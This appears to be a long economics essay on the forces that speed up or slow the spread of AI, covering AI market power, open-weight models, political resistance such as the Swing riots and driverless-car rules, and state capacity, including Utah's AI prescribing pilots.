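Korinek and Vipra explain that AI has the cost structure of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one seller can supply the market more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive, running it is cheap, and one model can serve many industries. Suppose a model costs $600 million to train, is out of date after a year, and costs $60 per unit of work to run, and customers buy 100 million units a year. A single seller breaks even at $66. Five sellers that each train a model and share the market equally must charge $90 to break even, which is a μ of 1.5. The firm in the first example would automate at $66 but not at $90.

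A single seller has no reason to charge as little as $66. Five competing sellers may push the price down to $60, where all of them lose money. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of new entrants and losses before a shake-out left one or a few dominant companies.

AI has not followed that path so far. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's GPT-4 series, including Microsoft's, had 69% of the generative AI market. Less than a year later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can enter.

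The amount needed has since grown. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Fewer developers can survive when costs grow faster than the market, and Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear which will grow faster. They expect AI to be less prone to monopoly than social networks in one respect, because a chatbot's users gain little when other people join. But a developer whose unreleased models help its own programmers could improve faster than its rivals and pull further ahead.

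Chips are a more concentrated market than models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data center graphics processors, the chips most developers use. Developers add their own mark-up to a price that already includes the chipmaker's. If chips were the entire cost of running AI and each company charged 1.5 times its costs, the final price would be 2.25 times the cost of making the chips. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, can avoid the chipmaker's mark-up. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. This integration lowers costs, but a company that controls both chips and models could refuse to supply its rivals.

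### Competition from open-weight models

Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computers can then run an open-weight model or sell access to it. Companies that sell access have no training costs to recover, so competition can push the price close to the cost of running the model. This limits what the developers of closed models can charge for similar work.

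How tight the limit is depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. In September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. Mozilla favors open models, but its estimate of the time gap, 4.4 months, is close to Epoch AI's.

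With a gap this short, a developer can charge a high mark-up for a new capability for only a few months. The price data are consistent with this. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached benchmark score falls 66% a quarter at first, but only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest developers may briefly charge a premium until competition removes it. Another possibility is that engineers make the easiest savings first.

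Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers keep cutting the cost of any given level of performance themselves. The size of that threat matters to the developers' shareholders, but a firm that wants cheap AI gains whether open models or the leading developers lower the price. If available technology grew by 30% a year and open models trailed by three to six months, a country that used only open models would be only 6 to 12% below the frontier.

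Benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models in some work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive tasks, such as back-office automation, while closed developers could pull ahead where they can train directly on feedback from users. Repetitive office work is a large part of what firms would automate first, so open models could hold down μ where it matters most in the next few years.

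Open weights do not remove the shortage of chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights allows other companies to serve the customers Moonshot cannot. But if they are all short of chips, the price of using the model stays above cost, and the profit goes to whoever owns the chips. Open developers also need income. Meta could give its Llama models away because it made its money from advertising, and a developer without such an income may stop publishing its best models.

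Firms that have reorganized around AI are more exposed to price increases. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that once a firm has cut its workforce, AI companies acting together could raise prices and take most of what the firm had saved. This is the hold-up problem again, with the AI seller in the position of the worker. In the first example, the firm would pay at most $70 for AI before switching. After spending the $10 on reorganizing, it would pay up to $80 rather than go back to people, and more if hiring and training them was costly. An open model that could take over the work would protect the firm, if changing models did not require another reorganization.

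### When developers hold a model back

A developer can also decide not to sell a capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Ordinary customers cannot buy such a model at any price, which is equivalent to an infinite μ in the automation condition.

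How far a pause sets customers back depends on how long it lasts. If available technology grew by 30% a year, customers who received every new model a year late would be 23% behind. One developer acting alone probably cannot cause a delay that long, because customers can switch to a rival as soon as it offers something equally good. The delay would be longer if the other leading developers paused too, or if a government required them to. Raschka's figures are little help in estimating this delay, because they are measured from a closed model's public release, and developers may already have had equally good private models for some time.

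A pause to improve a filter might even speed up adoption in the long run, because a serious case of misuse could lead to restrictions that last much longer than the pause.

Developers can also release a model to some customers before others. OpenAI gave several companies early access to GPT-4, including the language-learning company Duolingo, the payments company Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley. Korinek and Vipra worry that this puts those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. A few months' head start matters little unless the favored firm uses it to build procedures and collect data that rivals can't copy.

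### Dominant firms that use AI

In American data, large firms have adopted AI faster than small ones. Adoption across the economy also depends on whether other firms learn from them, and a dominant firm has good reason to prevent that. It can keep its methods secret, hire the people who understand them and buy start-ups that might compete. Korinek and Vipra describe all three tactics in the AI industry itself. Most developers freely shared their research on model designs until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and competition led them to stop. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

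The adoption equation can include this if leaders and followers have different adoption rates. Suppose that leading firms have 30% of the economy's workers and capital and an adoption rate λ of 0.5, while the rest have a λ of 0.05. If available technology grows by 30% a year, technology in use settles at 29% of what is available. Now suppose that the leaders double their own rate but guard their know-how so well that the followers' rate halves. Technology in use then settles at 28%, almost the same as before, although the gap between leaders and followers has widened.

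If the leaders instead expanded to half of the economy at their original λ, technology in use would rise to 38% of the frontier even if followers learned nothing. Concentration can therefore replace diffusion when the best firms win customers by charging less, but not when a dominant firm keeps its prices high and sells no more than before.

Two well-known studies suggest that know-how has been spreading more slowly. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, economists at the OECD, found that from the early 2000s the world's most productive firms pulled away from other firms in the same industries. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates modeled the decline in American business dynamism, including the falling rate at which new firms appear, and concluded that the main cause was weaker diffusion of knowledge from leading firms to their followers. Both studies concern the years before generative AI.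 Small firms can rent the same AI model as large ones on the day it is released, whereas they could not rent the custom-built software that large firms relied on. But Korinek and Vipra expect a manufacturer to get the most from AI by training it further on its own records of production, quality and deliveries, which rivals cannot rent.

Large firms also pay for much of the innovation that others later use. By late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, while Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Profits from software, search and online shopping helped to create competition in AI models, which keeps μ down. But the money came with conditions. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing, and OpenAI asked investors in its 2024 funding round not to invest in its rivals. A growth model that assumes breaking up large technology companies would speed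 the spread of AI would also have to account for the loss of research funded by their profits. Nobody has measured that trade-off for AI.

### Whether concentration could prevent a growth take-off

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, argues that if AI concentrates wealth and power enough, the growth that AI growth models predict may never arrive. He presents this as an unlikely worst case. In his scenario, only a few companies can afford to build AI. To keep up with rival countries, governments help finance these companies and exempt them from rules on land use, energy and data. The companies use their cheap capital to buy suppliers and customers. Their owners gain political power, partly because governments need new sources of revenue once fewer people pay income tax, and partly because the owners can cut off anyone's access to AI.

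Carvalho adds two processes that could happen even if AI were cheap and widely available. Elites accepted public schools, health care and welfare in the past partly because they needed workers and feared revolt, so they may dismantle these institutions once machines do the work. People may also stop learning skills at which AI beats them. A student who reads that an AI system outperforms 85% of entrants in programming contests has less reason to learn programming, and if fewer students learn such skills, the next generation of workers will be easier to replace.

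Not all of this would reduce growth. Carvalho suggests that GDP could shrink if rich families had robots grow their food and build their houses, because nobody would be selling those goods. The food and houses would still be produced, so the lower GDP would not mean that output had fallen.

A loss of human skills could greatly reduce output as long as some essential task needed people. In the weak-link model, if machines could do unlimited amounts of everything else, halving people's skills at their remaining tasks would halve output. But owners would then have a reason to pay for schools, because they would still need skilled workers. If owners needed no workers, losing skills would be a disaster for the people who lost them but would not hold back output. The argument for harm to output is strongest for the transition to full automation, when the economy still depends on people but students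 expect their skills to become worthless and each company leaves training to others.

History offers little guidance on how likely this is. The closest precedent Carvalho finds is the fate of indigenous societies under colonial rule, where outsiders took land and children by force. He also accepts that the market for AI models may not become concentrated, and thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model in January 2025. Since then, open models have stayed within a few months of the leading models. But he notes that governments could restrict open models for security reasons, and that the companies selling AI applications could become the new monopolists.

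If AI could do any job, concentration would prevent a take-off only by stopping investment, for example because owners feared that whoever held power would seize what they built. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, if this fear cut the savings rate from 20% to 5%, the cost of a digital worker at which growth becomes explosive would fall from about $15,000 to about $2,100. The cost of digital workers would drop from the first threshold to the second in about nine months if it fell as fast as Roodman and Bye's prices, and in less than three years at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate. In this model, a political crisis that cut investment by three quarters would delay explosive growth by a few years at most, and only a much deeper or longer collapse would prevent it.

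## When the losers from a technology can block it politically

A law can keep people in a job long after a cheap AI system could do it. If a city bans driverless taxis, they will stay off its streets however cheap they become. In the automation condition, a ban makes the cost c infinite. Some collective agreements do the same for the employers that sign them, while a law binds every firm in its territory, including new firms that would otherwise take the work.

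Economists have modeled political blocking since at least the early 1990s. Their models differ mainly in who does the blocking.

### Voters, protected groups and rulers

*Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) models a majority vote on whether to allow or ban the next technology. People live for three periods. Some spend the first two learning a technology so that they can manage it in the third, while the rest remain ordinary workers. Managers of the old technology, and people training to become managers, prefer a ban, because young workers would otherwise leave them to learn the new one. The young have no skills to protect, so they vote for the new technology. Old workers without special skills tend to vote for it too, since it would reduce competition for ordinary jobs.

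The economy ends up adopting either every new technology or none, depending on how many people have old skills at the start. In a later version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), the economy goes through a long cycle instead. People who gained from one innovation ban the next, and growth resumes only as they leave the economy. A ban that lasted until today's professionals retired would be very long compared with the pace of AI progress.

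Young people might also support AI less reliably than they do in the model. Danish firms that adopted AI cut back most on hiring young graduates, so these graduates could reasonably vote with the older professionals.

In *Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997), a protected group in each industry decides whether to block a better technology. Its members have the sole right to supply labor or other inputs to firms that use a particular production method. They compare the income from this right with what they would earn in open competition, and they can keep inferior methods in use because nobody may undercut them. Prescott and Parente calculate that ending such arrangements could roughly triple output in a poor country without any extra inputs. *Monopoly Rights Can Reduce Income Big Time* (Herrendorf and Teixeira, 2003) finds even larger losses when the protected groups work in industries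 that make capital goods, because protection there also makes investment more expensive. By that reasoning, protecting the trades that build data centers and power lines would reduce output more than protecting hairdressers.

The tripling comes from a model rather than a measurement, but there is evidence that such protection lowers productivity. Bridgman (2015) cites research on American iron ore mines, where output per worker rose greatly after cheap Brazilian ore entered the market. He explains that restrictive work rules transfer a firm's surplus to its workers, and that competition shrinks this surplus, leaving less for the rules to transfer.

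Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubt that economic losers explain much. The Luddites, skilled English textile workers who fought mechanization, failed to stop it. And a group powerful enough to block a technology could usually do better by allowing it and taxing the gains. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people block a technology when it threatens their hold on power. In their model, a ruler who also owns the old industry blocks a new technology if

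(q − s) × T + π − s × R > C

Here q is the ruler's chance of staying in power after blocking the technology, and s is the chance after allowing it. T is the income that comes with power, π is the profit from the old industry, R is the most the ruler could raise by taxing the new one, and C is the cost of blocking. Suppose T is $100 million, π is $20 million, R is $50 million and C is $5 million. A ruler who is certain to stay in power either way would lose $30 million by blocking, before paying C. If allowing the technology cuts the chance of staying in power from 90% to 50%, blocking brings an expected gain of $35 million before paying C, so the ruler blocks.

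In the model in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006), rulers are most likely to block a new technology when they face limited competition for power but still fear losing it. Rulers who face strong competition allow the technology because citizens can replace a ruler who holds back the economy. Secure rulers allow it because it does not endanger them.

Railways fit this pattern. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track, Germany 5,856 km and the Russian Empire only 501 km. Landowners dominated politics in all three countries, but those in Britain and Germany expected to keep their influence as industry grew. Russia's rulers feared that industry would bring revolution, and changed course only after defeat in the Crimean War showed how much backwardness had weakened them. Acemoglu and Robinson called this explanation of the difference speculative.

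| Model | Who decides | What they compare | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell and Ríos-Rull | A majority of voters | Their own lifetime income with and without the new technology | Stagnation, permanently or in long spells |
| Prescott and Parente | A protected group in each industry | Income from protection and income under competition | A lower level of output |
| Acemoglu and Robinson | A ruler | The gains from growth and the risk of losing power | Stagnation where rulers are insecure but face little competition |

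In the last model, all citizens gain from new technology, so competition for office pushes rulers to allow it. But if most voters in a democracy expected to lose their jobs to AI, the same competition would push politicians to block it.

All three models also rule out a deal in which the winners compensate the losers. Krusell and Ríos-Rull warn that allowing such payments could fundamentally change their predictions. Acemoglu and Robinson think a deal would fail because nobody could hold the winners to their promise once the losers had given up power.

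### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm laborers had no vote in 1830, but they could still make new machinery dangerous to own. Threshing, which separates grain from husks, had provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of about five. Between 1830 and 1832, laborers and local craftsmen across 45 counties took part in more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and machine-breaking. They signed threatening letters "Captain Swing," after an imaginary leader.

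Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines, and compared 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% in those without. To test whether the machines caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which was hard to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, though they had no less unrest than other parishes before 1830.

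This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The soil comparison implies that each extra machine led to more than six riots, while a simpler comparison gives about 0.4. One reason for the difference is that the advertisements miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements.

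In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, probably because workers there could find other jobs. AI could leave workers without that option if it took over work in many industries at once. Voth draws a different lesson in the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), arguing that welfare payments make it possible to adopt such technology without unrest.

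It is less clear whether the riots slowed mechanization. The army suppressed them, and a special court passed 252 death sentences. But according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, many farmers then put their machines away to placate their laborers, and some did so on their landlords' orders. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), the discussion paper that preceded the article, reported that affected areas adopted and patented less new technology for decades. The published article omits this result, so the result deserves less weight than the evidence on what caused the riots.

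### Whether regulation could prevent explosive growth

Farmers who gave up threshing machines in Kent had little effect on the world economy. To prevent explosive growth from AI, blocking would have to cover most of the world and last for decades, so Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent it. They consider limits on large training runs, bans on using AI for certain work, and copyright rules that deny developers data.

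Blocking has to be widespread to hold down world growth, because a few countries that allow AI could be enough to restart it. Suppose countries with 20% of world output let AI spread and grow by 30% a year, while the rest block it and grow by 2%. World output grows by less than 8% in the first year. After ten years, the countries that allow AI produce about three quarters of world output, and world growth is almost 23%. Every government that blocks AI can see how much growth it would gain by allowing it.

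Limits on training also become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ after two and a half to four and a half years, so many more groups could afford to train it.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself as a precedent. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain restricted exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers still got machines, plans and people out. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from others, but it is weaker evidence on whether countries can restrain their own use of one.

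Nuclear power is a better test of self-restraint. Leicht notes in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that both superpowers wanted it, but American construction stalled after the Three Mile Island accident, and Chernobyl made the Soviet Union wary. This happened without a treaty, because a frightening accident can turn the public in many countries against a technology at once. Erdil and Besiroglu instead expect AI to follow the path of nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control because governments wanted them so badly. Which comparison fits better depends on how much a country gives up by going without the technology. Countries without nuclear power could burn coal and gas, but a country without AI would have no substitute for a workforce it could expand at will.

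In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether the potential gains from AI would be large enough to overcome political resistance. Besiroglu argues that the gains would create powerful pressure to remove or evade restrictions. Clancy replies that this assumes AI is already powerful enough to produce those gains, which regulation and other obstacles might prevent. He thinks no single rule would stop explosive growth, but thousands of permits, licenses and trials could together slow it because democracies take a long time to change each one. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, still ranks regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth.

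The national gain may also matter less to politicians than Besiroglu supposes, because even a tenfold rise in output does not change the vote of a lawyer who expects to receive none of it.

### What happens if some tasks stay closed

Governments are more likely to close some tasks to AI than all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula that covers this case. Let f be the share of tasks that only people do. Machines do unlimited amounts of everything else, and all workers move into the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

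(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If 10% of tasks are closed and σ is 1/3, output rises about 32-fold.

This combines two effects. Unlimited machine work on 90% of tasks raises output 3.2-fold, by the same calculation as for free software. The whole workforce also now does only the remaining tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers.

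The second effect disappears if the law that keeps AI out of a task also keeps out displaced workers. Medical licensing, for example, excludes a laid-off accountant as well as an AI system.

| Share of tasks closed to AI | Rise in output if displaced workers can move in | Years of 30% growth this allows | Rise in output if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8-fold | 4 | 1.4-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 8 | 2-fold |
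| 10% | 32-fold | 13 | 3.2-fold |
| 5% | 89-fold | 17 | 4.5-fold |

A permanent ban on automating some tasks therefore caps the level of output, but growth can be explosive until output nears the cap. A 32-fold rise averages 41% a year if it takes ten years, and 9% if it takes forty. With 25% of tasks closed, an eightfold rise over twenty years averages 11% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that closing that many tasks, with σ at 1/3, could plausibly prevent explosive growth, though they consider both values pessimistic. Closing 10% of tasks could also prevent it if licensing kept displaced workers out of those tasks, because the cap would then allow only about four years of 30% growth.

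The formula overstates the gains because it assumes unlimited machine work. If AI increased the work done on each open task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even if the law opened every task to AI.

Keeping a task closed to AI also sacrifices more output as other tasks open. When people still do every task, opening the first 1% to AI raises output by about 1.5%. When people do only the last 10%, opening one more percentage point raises it by 17%. The people in closed tasks receive a growing share of income, because almost everything else has become cheap. They therefore have more to lose from ending their protection, while everyone else has more to gain. A model with a fixed f leaves out this conflict.

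### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis have provoked open political conflict because they replace a visible group of workers on public streets. In September 2026, some members of the Minneapolis city council wanted to require a human monitor in the driver's seat. MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) reports that these members cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers. Companies would have to pay the monitors at least the minimum wage, according to Rogelberg's *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (2026). This requirement would come close to a ban, as would any rule that keeps a paid worker beside the machine.

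Two San Diego council members arranged to appear with transportation workers and labor leaders to address the expansion of driverless cars (KPBS, *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The council then called for more safeguards on the cars, which had recently made headlines for getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). State agencies license driverless cars in California, so the council could only ask for more power, which it did in a resolution calling for local control (San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

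The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed California bills that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

California itself imposed a much larger restriction when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, so one state's order affected passengers in others. The cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

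A growth modeler should treat these restrictions differently. California can lift its order once Waymo fixes the problem, so better technology shortens the delay. A rule requiring a monitor to protect jobs has no such end point. Safer cars would make the monitor's work more clearly unnecessary, but they would not end the rule.

### Licensed professions and data centers

Licensing laws already bar AI from many tasks, although legislators wrote most of them to exclude unqualified people. Clancy's list of licensed fields includes medicine, law, accounting, engineering, plumbing and cosmetology. Some newer laws target AI specifically. An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits AI systems from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed therapists use them for administrative work.

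About a fifth of employed Americans hold a license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even if AI could do none of their work, but could do all other work without limit, output could rise about 11-fold if other workers could move freely into the licensed jobs, or 2.2-fold if they could not. The share of work closed to AI is probably much smaller than a fifth, because most licensing laws reserve particular acts, such as prescribing a drug, and allow AI to do much of the preparation.

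Opposition to data centers restricts the supply of AI rather than its use. Residents may object to the noise, the demand for power and water, or the loss of land. By March 2025, Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, had counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had delayed or, less often, blocked. A developer refused by one county can try another, and Besiroglu expects companies to build far from cities if unrest threatens them.

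Local opposition therefore mainly raises p, the price of AI work. A 20% increase would delay automation by about one month if p fell 13-fold a year, or three months if p halved each year. A state or national moratorium would do more, because it could limit how many AI systems can run. Such a limit would be easier to enforce than a ban on software because data centers are large and easy to find.

### Lobbying, customers and rival states

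AI companies have political power of their own. Leading the Future, a campaign fund launched in August 2025, supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. It started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. But the companies do not always win. Much of the industry had supported a proposed moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025.

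Customers can oppose the losers' push for a ban, but they are less organized. They would miss a service they use regularly, such as driverless taxis or AI medical advice, but not one they have never had. A technology is therefore easiest to ban before people adopt it.

Governments can also promote AI before anyone has lost a job. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, argues that research on the politics of automation focuses too much on compensating workers afterwards. Politicians can subsidize adoption, build infrastructure or restrict particular uses while winners and losers are still emerging. In a growth model, politics can therefore lower c as well as raise it.

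Workers may lose influence if employers no longer need them. Besiroglu suggests that AI could automate the suppression of protest, and that the owners of AI could shape its regulation. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model by Acemoglu and others in which those in power choose between redistribution, repression and limits on automation. In that model, automation and repression reinforce each other. Workers who object to automation may therefore be most able to block it early in the transition, while employers still depend on them.

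Rivalry between states also encourages adoption, as it did in Russia after the Crimean War. Acemoglu and Robinson's later model implies that rulers are less likely to block a technology when falling behind exposes them to attack. That pressure is likely to be strongest for AI research and military uses, and much weaker for taxis or therapy, where a country can fall behind without endangering itself. Leicht notes that America's rivals already have automated ports, but that this was not enough to overcome the dockworkers' union.

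## What state capacity does to the speed of adoption

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. After a government decides to allow or ban AI, officials still have to issue licenses, inspect firms and approve power lines. More capacity can speed up adoption or slow it down, because a state that can license a product within weeks can usually enforce a ban as well.

### What governments want and what they can carry out

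In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor could do as he wished with any subject but had trouble reaching most of them. An elected government today cannot seize a company on a whim, but it can tax most wages before workers receive them.

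State capacity is close to what Mann calls infrastructural power, a state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. *State Capacity as Power* (2016) points out that researchers often confuse state capacity with a state's independence from interest groups or with the quality of its government. Capacity differs from quality because a government can be very good at carrying out a foolish policy.

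Besley and Persson's *The Origins of State Capacity* treats state capacity as the result of earlier governments' investments. In the model, a government chooses how heavily to tax and how well to protect property, but the courts and tax offices it inherits limit both choices. The larger the share of income people can earn off the books, the lower the maximum tax rate the state can collect. Suppose AI brings firms $100 billion in extra profit, and compensating displaced workers would cost $30 billion. A state that can collect 40% of the profit can afford the compensation, but one that can collect only 10% cannot, even if its government wants to pay.

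War prompted many of these investments. Britain introduced its first income tax during its wars with France, and the United States introduced its own during the Civil War. Capacity therefore tends to change slowly, and a growth model of the next ten years could treat it as fixed unless it includes a crisis on that scale.

Such a model could include capacity in c, the cost of reorganizing and getting permission. Let c₀ be that cost without any AI policy, h the amount by which a policy would change it if officials carried it out fully, and k the share that they manage to carry out. Then

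c = c₀ + k × h

Suppose c₀ is $30. A fast-licensing program meant to save firms $20 lowers c to $12 in a capable state, where k is 0.9, but only to $26 in a weak state, where k is 0.2. A restriction meant to add $100 raises c to $120 in the capable state and to $50 in the weak one. If AI work costs $5 and human work costs $80, firms in the capable state keep their workers, while many in the weak state get around the rule and automate.

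Adoption in the weak state may still be slower overall, even if it has no rules on AI, because c₀ is probably higher there. A firm that faces daily power cuts needs a generator, and if courts take years to rule, it cannot rely on a supplier's contract. In Besley and Persson's model, weak courts also limit how much firms can borrow, since lenders cannot count on collecting collateral.

k also depends on what a government is trying to control. In spring 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days. It then recovered as more Italians used tools that hide a user's location. A state that taxes wages reliably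 may still be unable to keep people off a website.

### Licensing: Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an office that can exempt one company's AI product from a state rule if the agency regulating the field agrees. Each exemption lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

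The office's first medical agreement lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check a random sample. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The board only advises the department, so it had no veto.

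Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. Doctors thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. These figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since started an independent review.

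After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases.

Utah went further in October 2026, when it let an AI system from another company, Nolla Health, prescribe new acne treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that doctors approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and review them afterwards for roughly the next 500. In the first stage, two doctors must independently approve each prescription, so the system probably saves them little time. To reach the second stage, it must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and hand over every case that its rules require. In the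 last stage, doctors may check as few as 10% of prescriptions.

A growth model could represent this kind of licensing as a c that starts high and falls as the AI system completes more cases. How quickly c falls depends on the tests that officials choose. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 renewals in total to qualify for the second phase. Utah now requires 250 in each group of drugs, so qualifying could take much longer for a rarely prescribed group.

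According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agree with Doctronic's system as often as they agree with each other. If that rate is near the 91% that the first reviewers reached, requiring 95% agreement with a single doctor would hold AI to a higher standard than doctors meet themselves. Nolla's threshold could still be reasonable, because doctors may disagree less about acne than about 191 different drugs.

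Utah's approach is hard to scale because each agreement covers one company and one product. The state can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, which makes it risky for a clinic to reorganize around the technology. The legislature would have to change the underlying law for c to fall across a whole profession. The office reports its findings to the legislature every year, and that evidence may affect adoption more than the pilots do.

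### AI inside government

Public employees make up nearly a fifth of the workforce in rich countries, so governments are large users of AI. They also issue the permits that other users need. If AI halved the time a planning office takes to process an application, it would lower c for every firm that applies.

Governments began using generative AI quickly. In *Generative AI Use and Challenges at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, counted 32 uses at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. A use can be anything from one office's experiment to a tool for a whole department, so these counts are a better measure of how widely agencies use the technology than of how heavily they use it.

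Evidence on productivity is weaker. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. When Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product among its own staff, it found no robust evidence that time savings made the department more productive. Self-reported savings don't measure what people do with the time they save, and a memo written faster may wait longer for approval.

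Governments can use their buying power to push down the price of AI. In August 2025, the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, arranged for each agency to get OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT for $1 for a year. At that price, nearly all the remaining cost is c. Much of it comes from old computer systems, because AI can't do much with records it cannot read. The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that an estimated 28% of central government systems were out of date.

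### Power lines and permits

Building a data center can take less time than connecting a power plant to the grid. *Queued Up* (2025), a survey by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that American power projects finished between 2000 and 2007 typically took less than two years from requesting a connection to operating, while those finished between 2018 and 2024 took more than four. Only 13% of the capacity developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

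Only part of this delay comes from weak state capacity. Private companies run much of the American grid, and developers file speculative requests that they later withdraw, which lengthens the queue for everyone. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, against roughly 50 in the United States. Most of China's new capacity was solar, which on average produces far less than its maximum, so the difference in electricity generated was smaller. Even so, China will probably run short of power for AI later than the United States.

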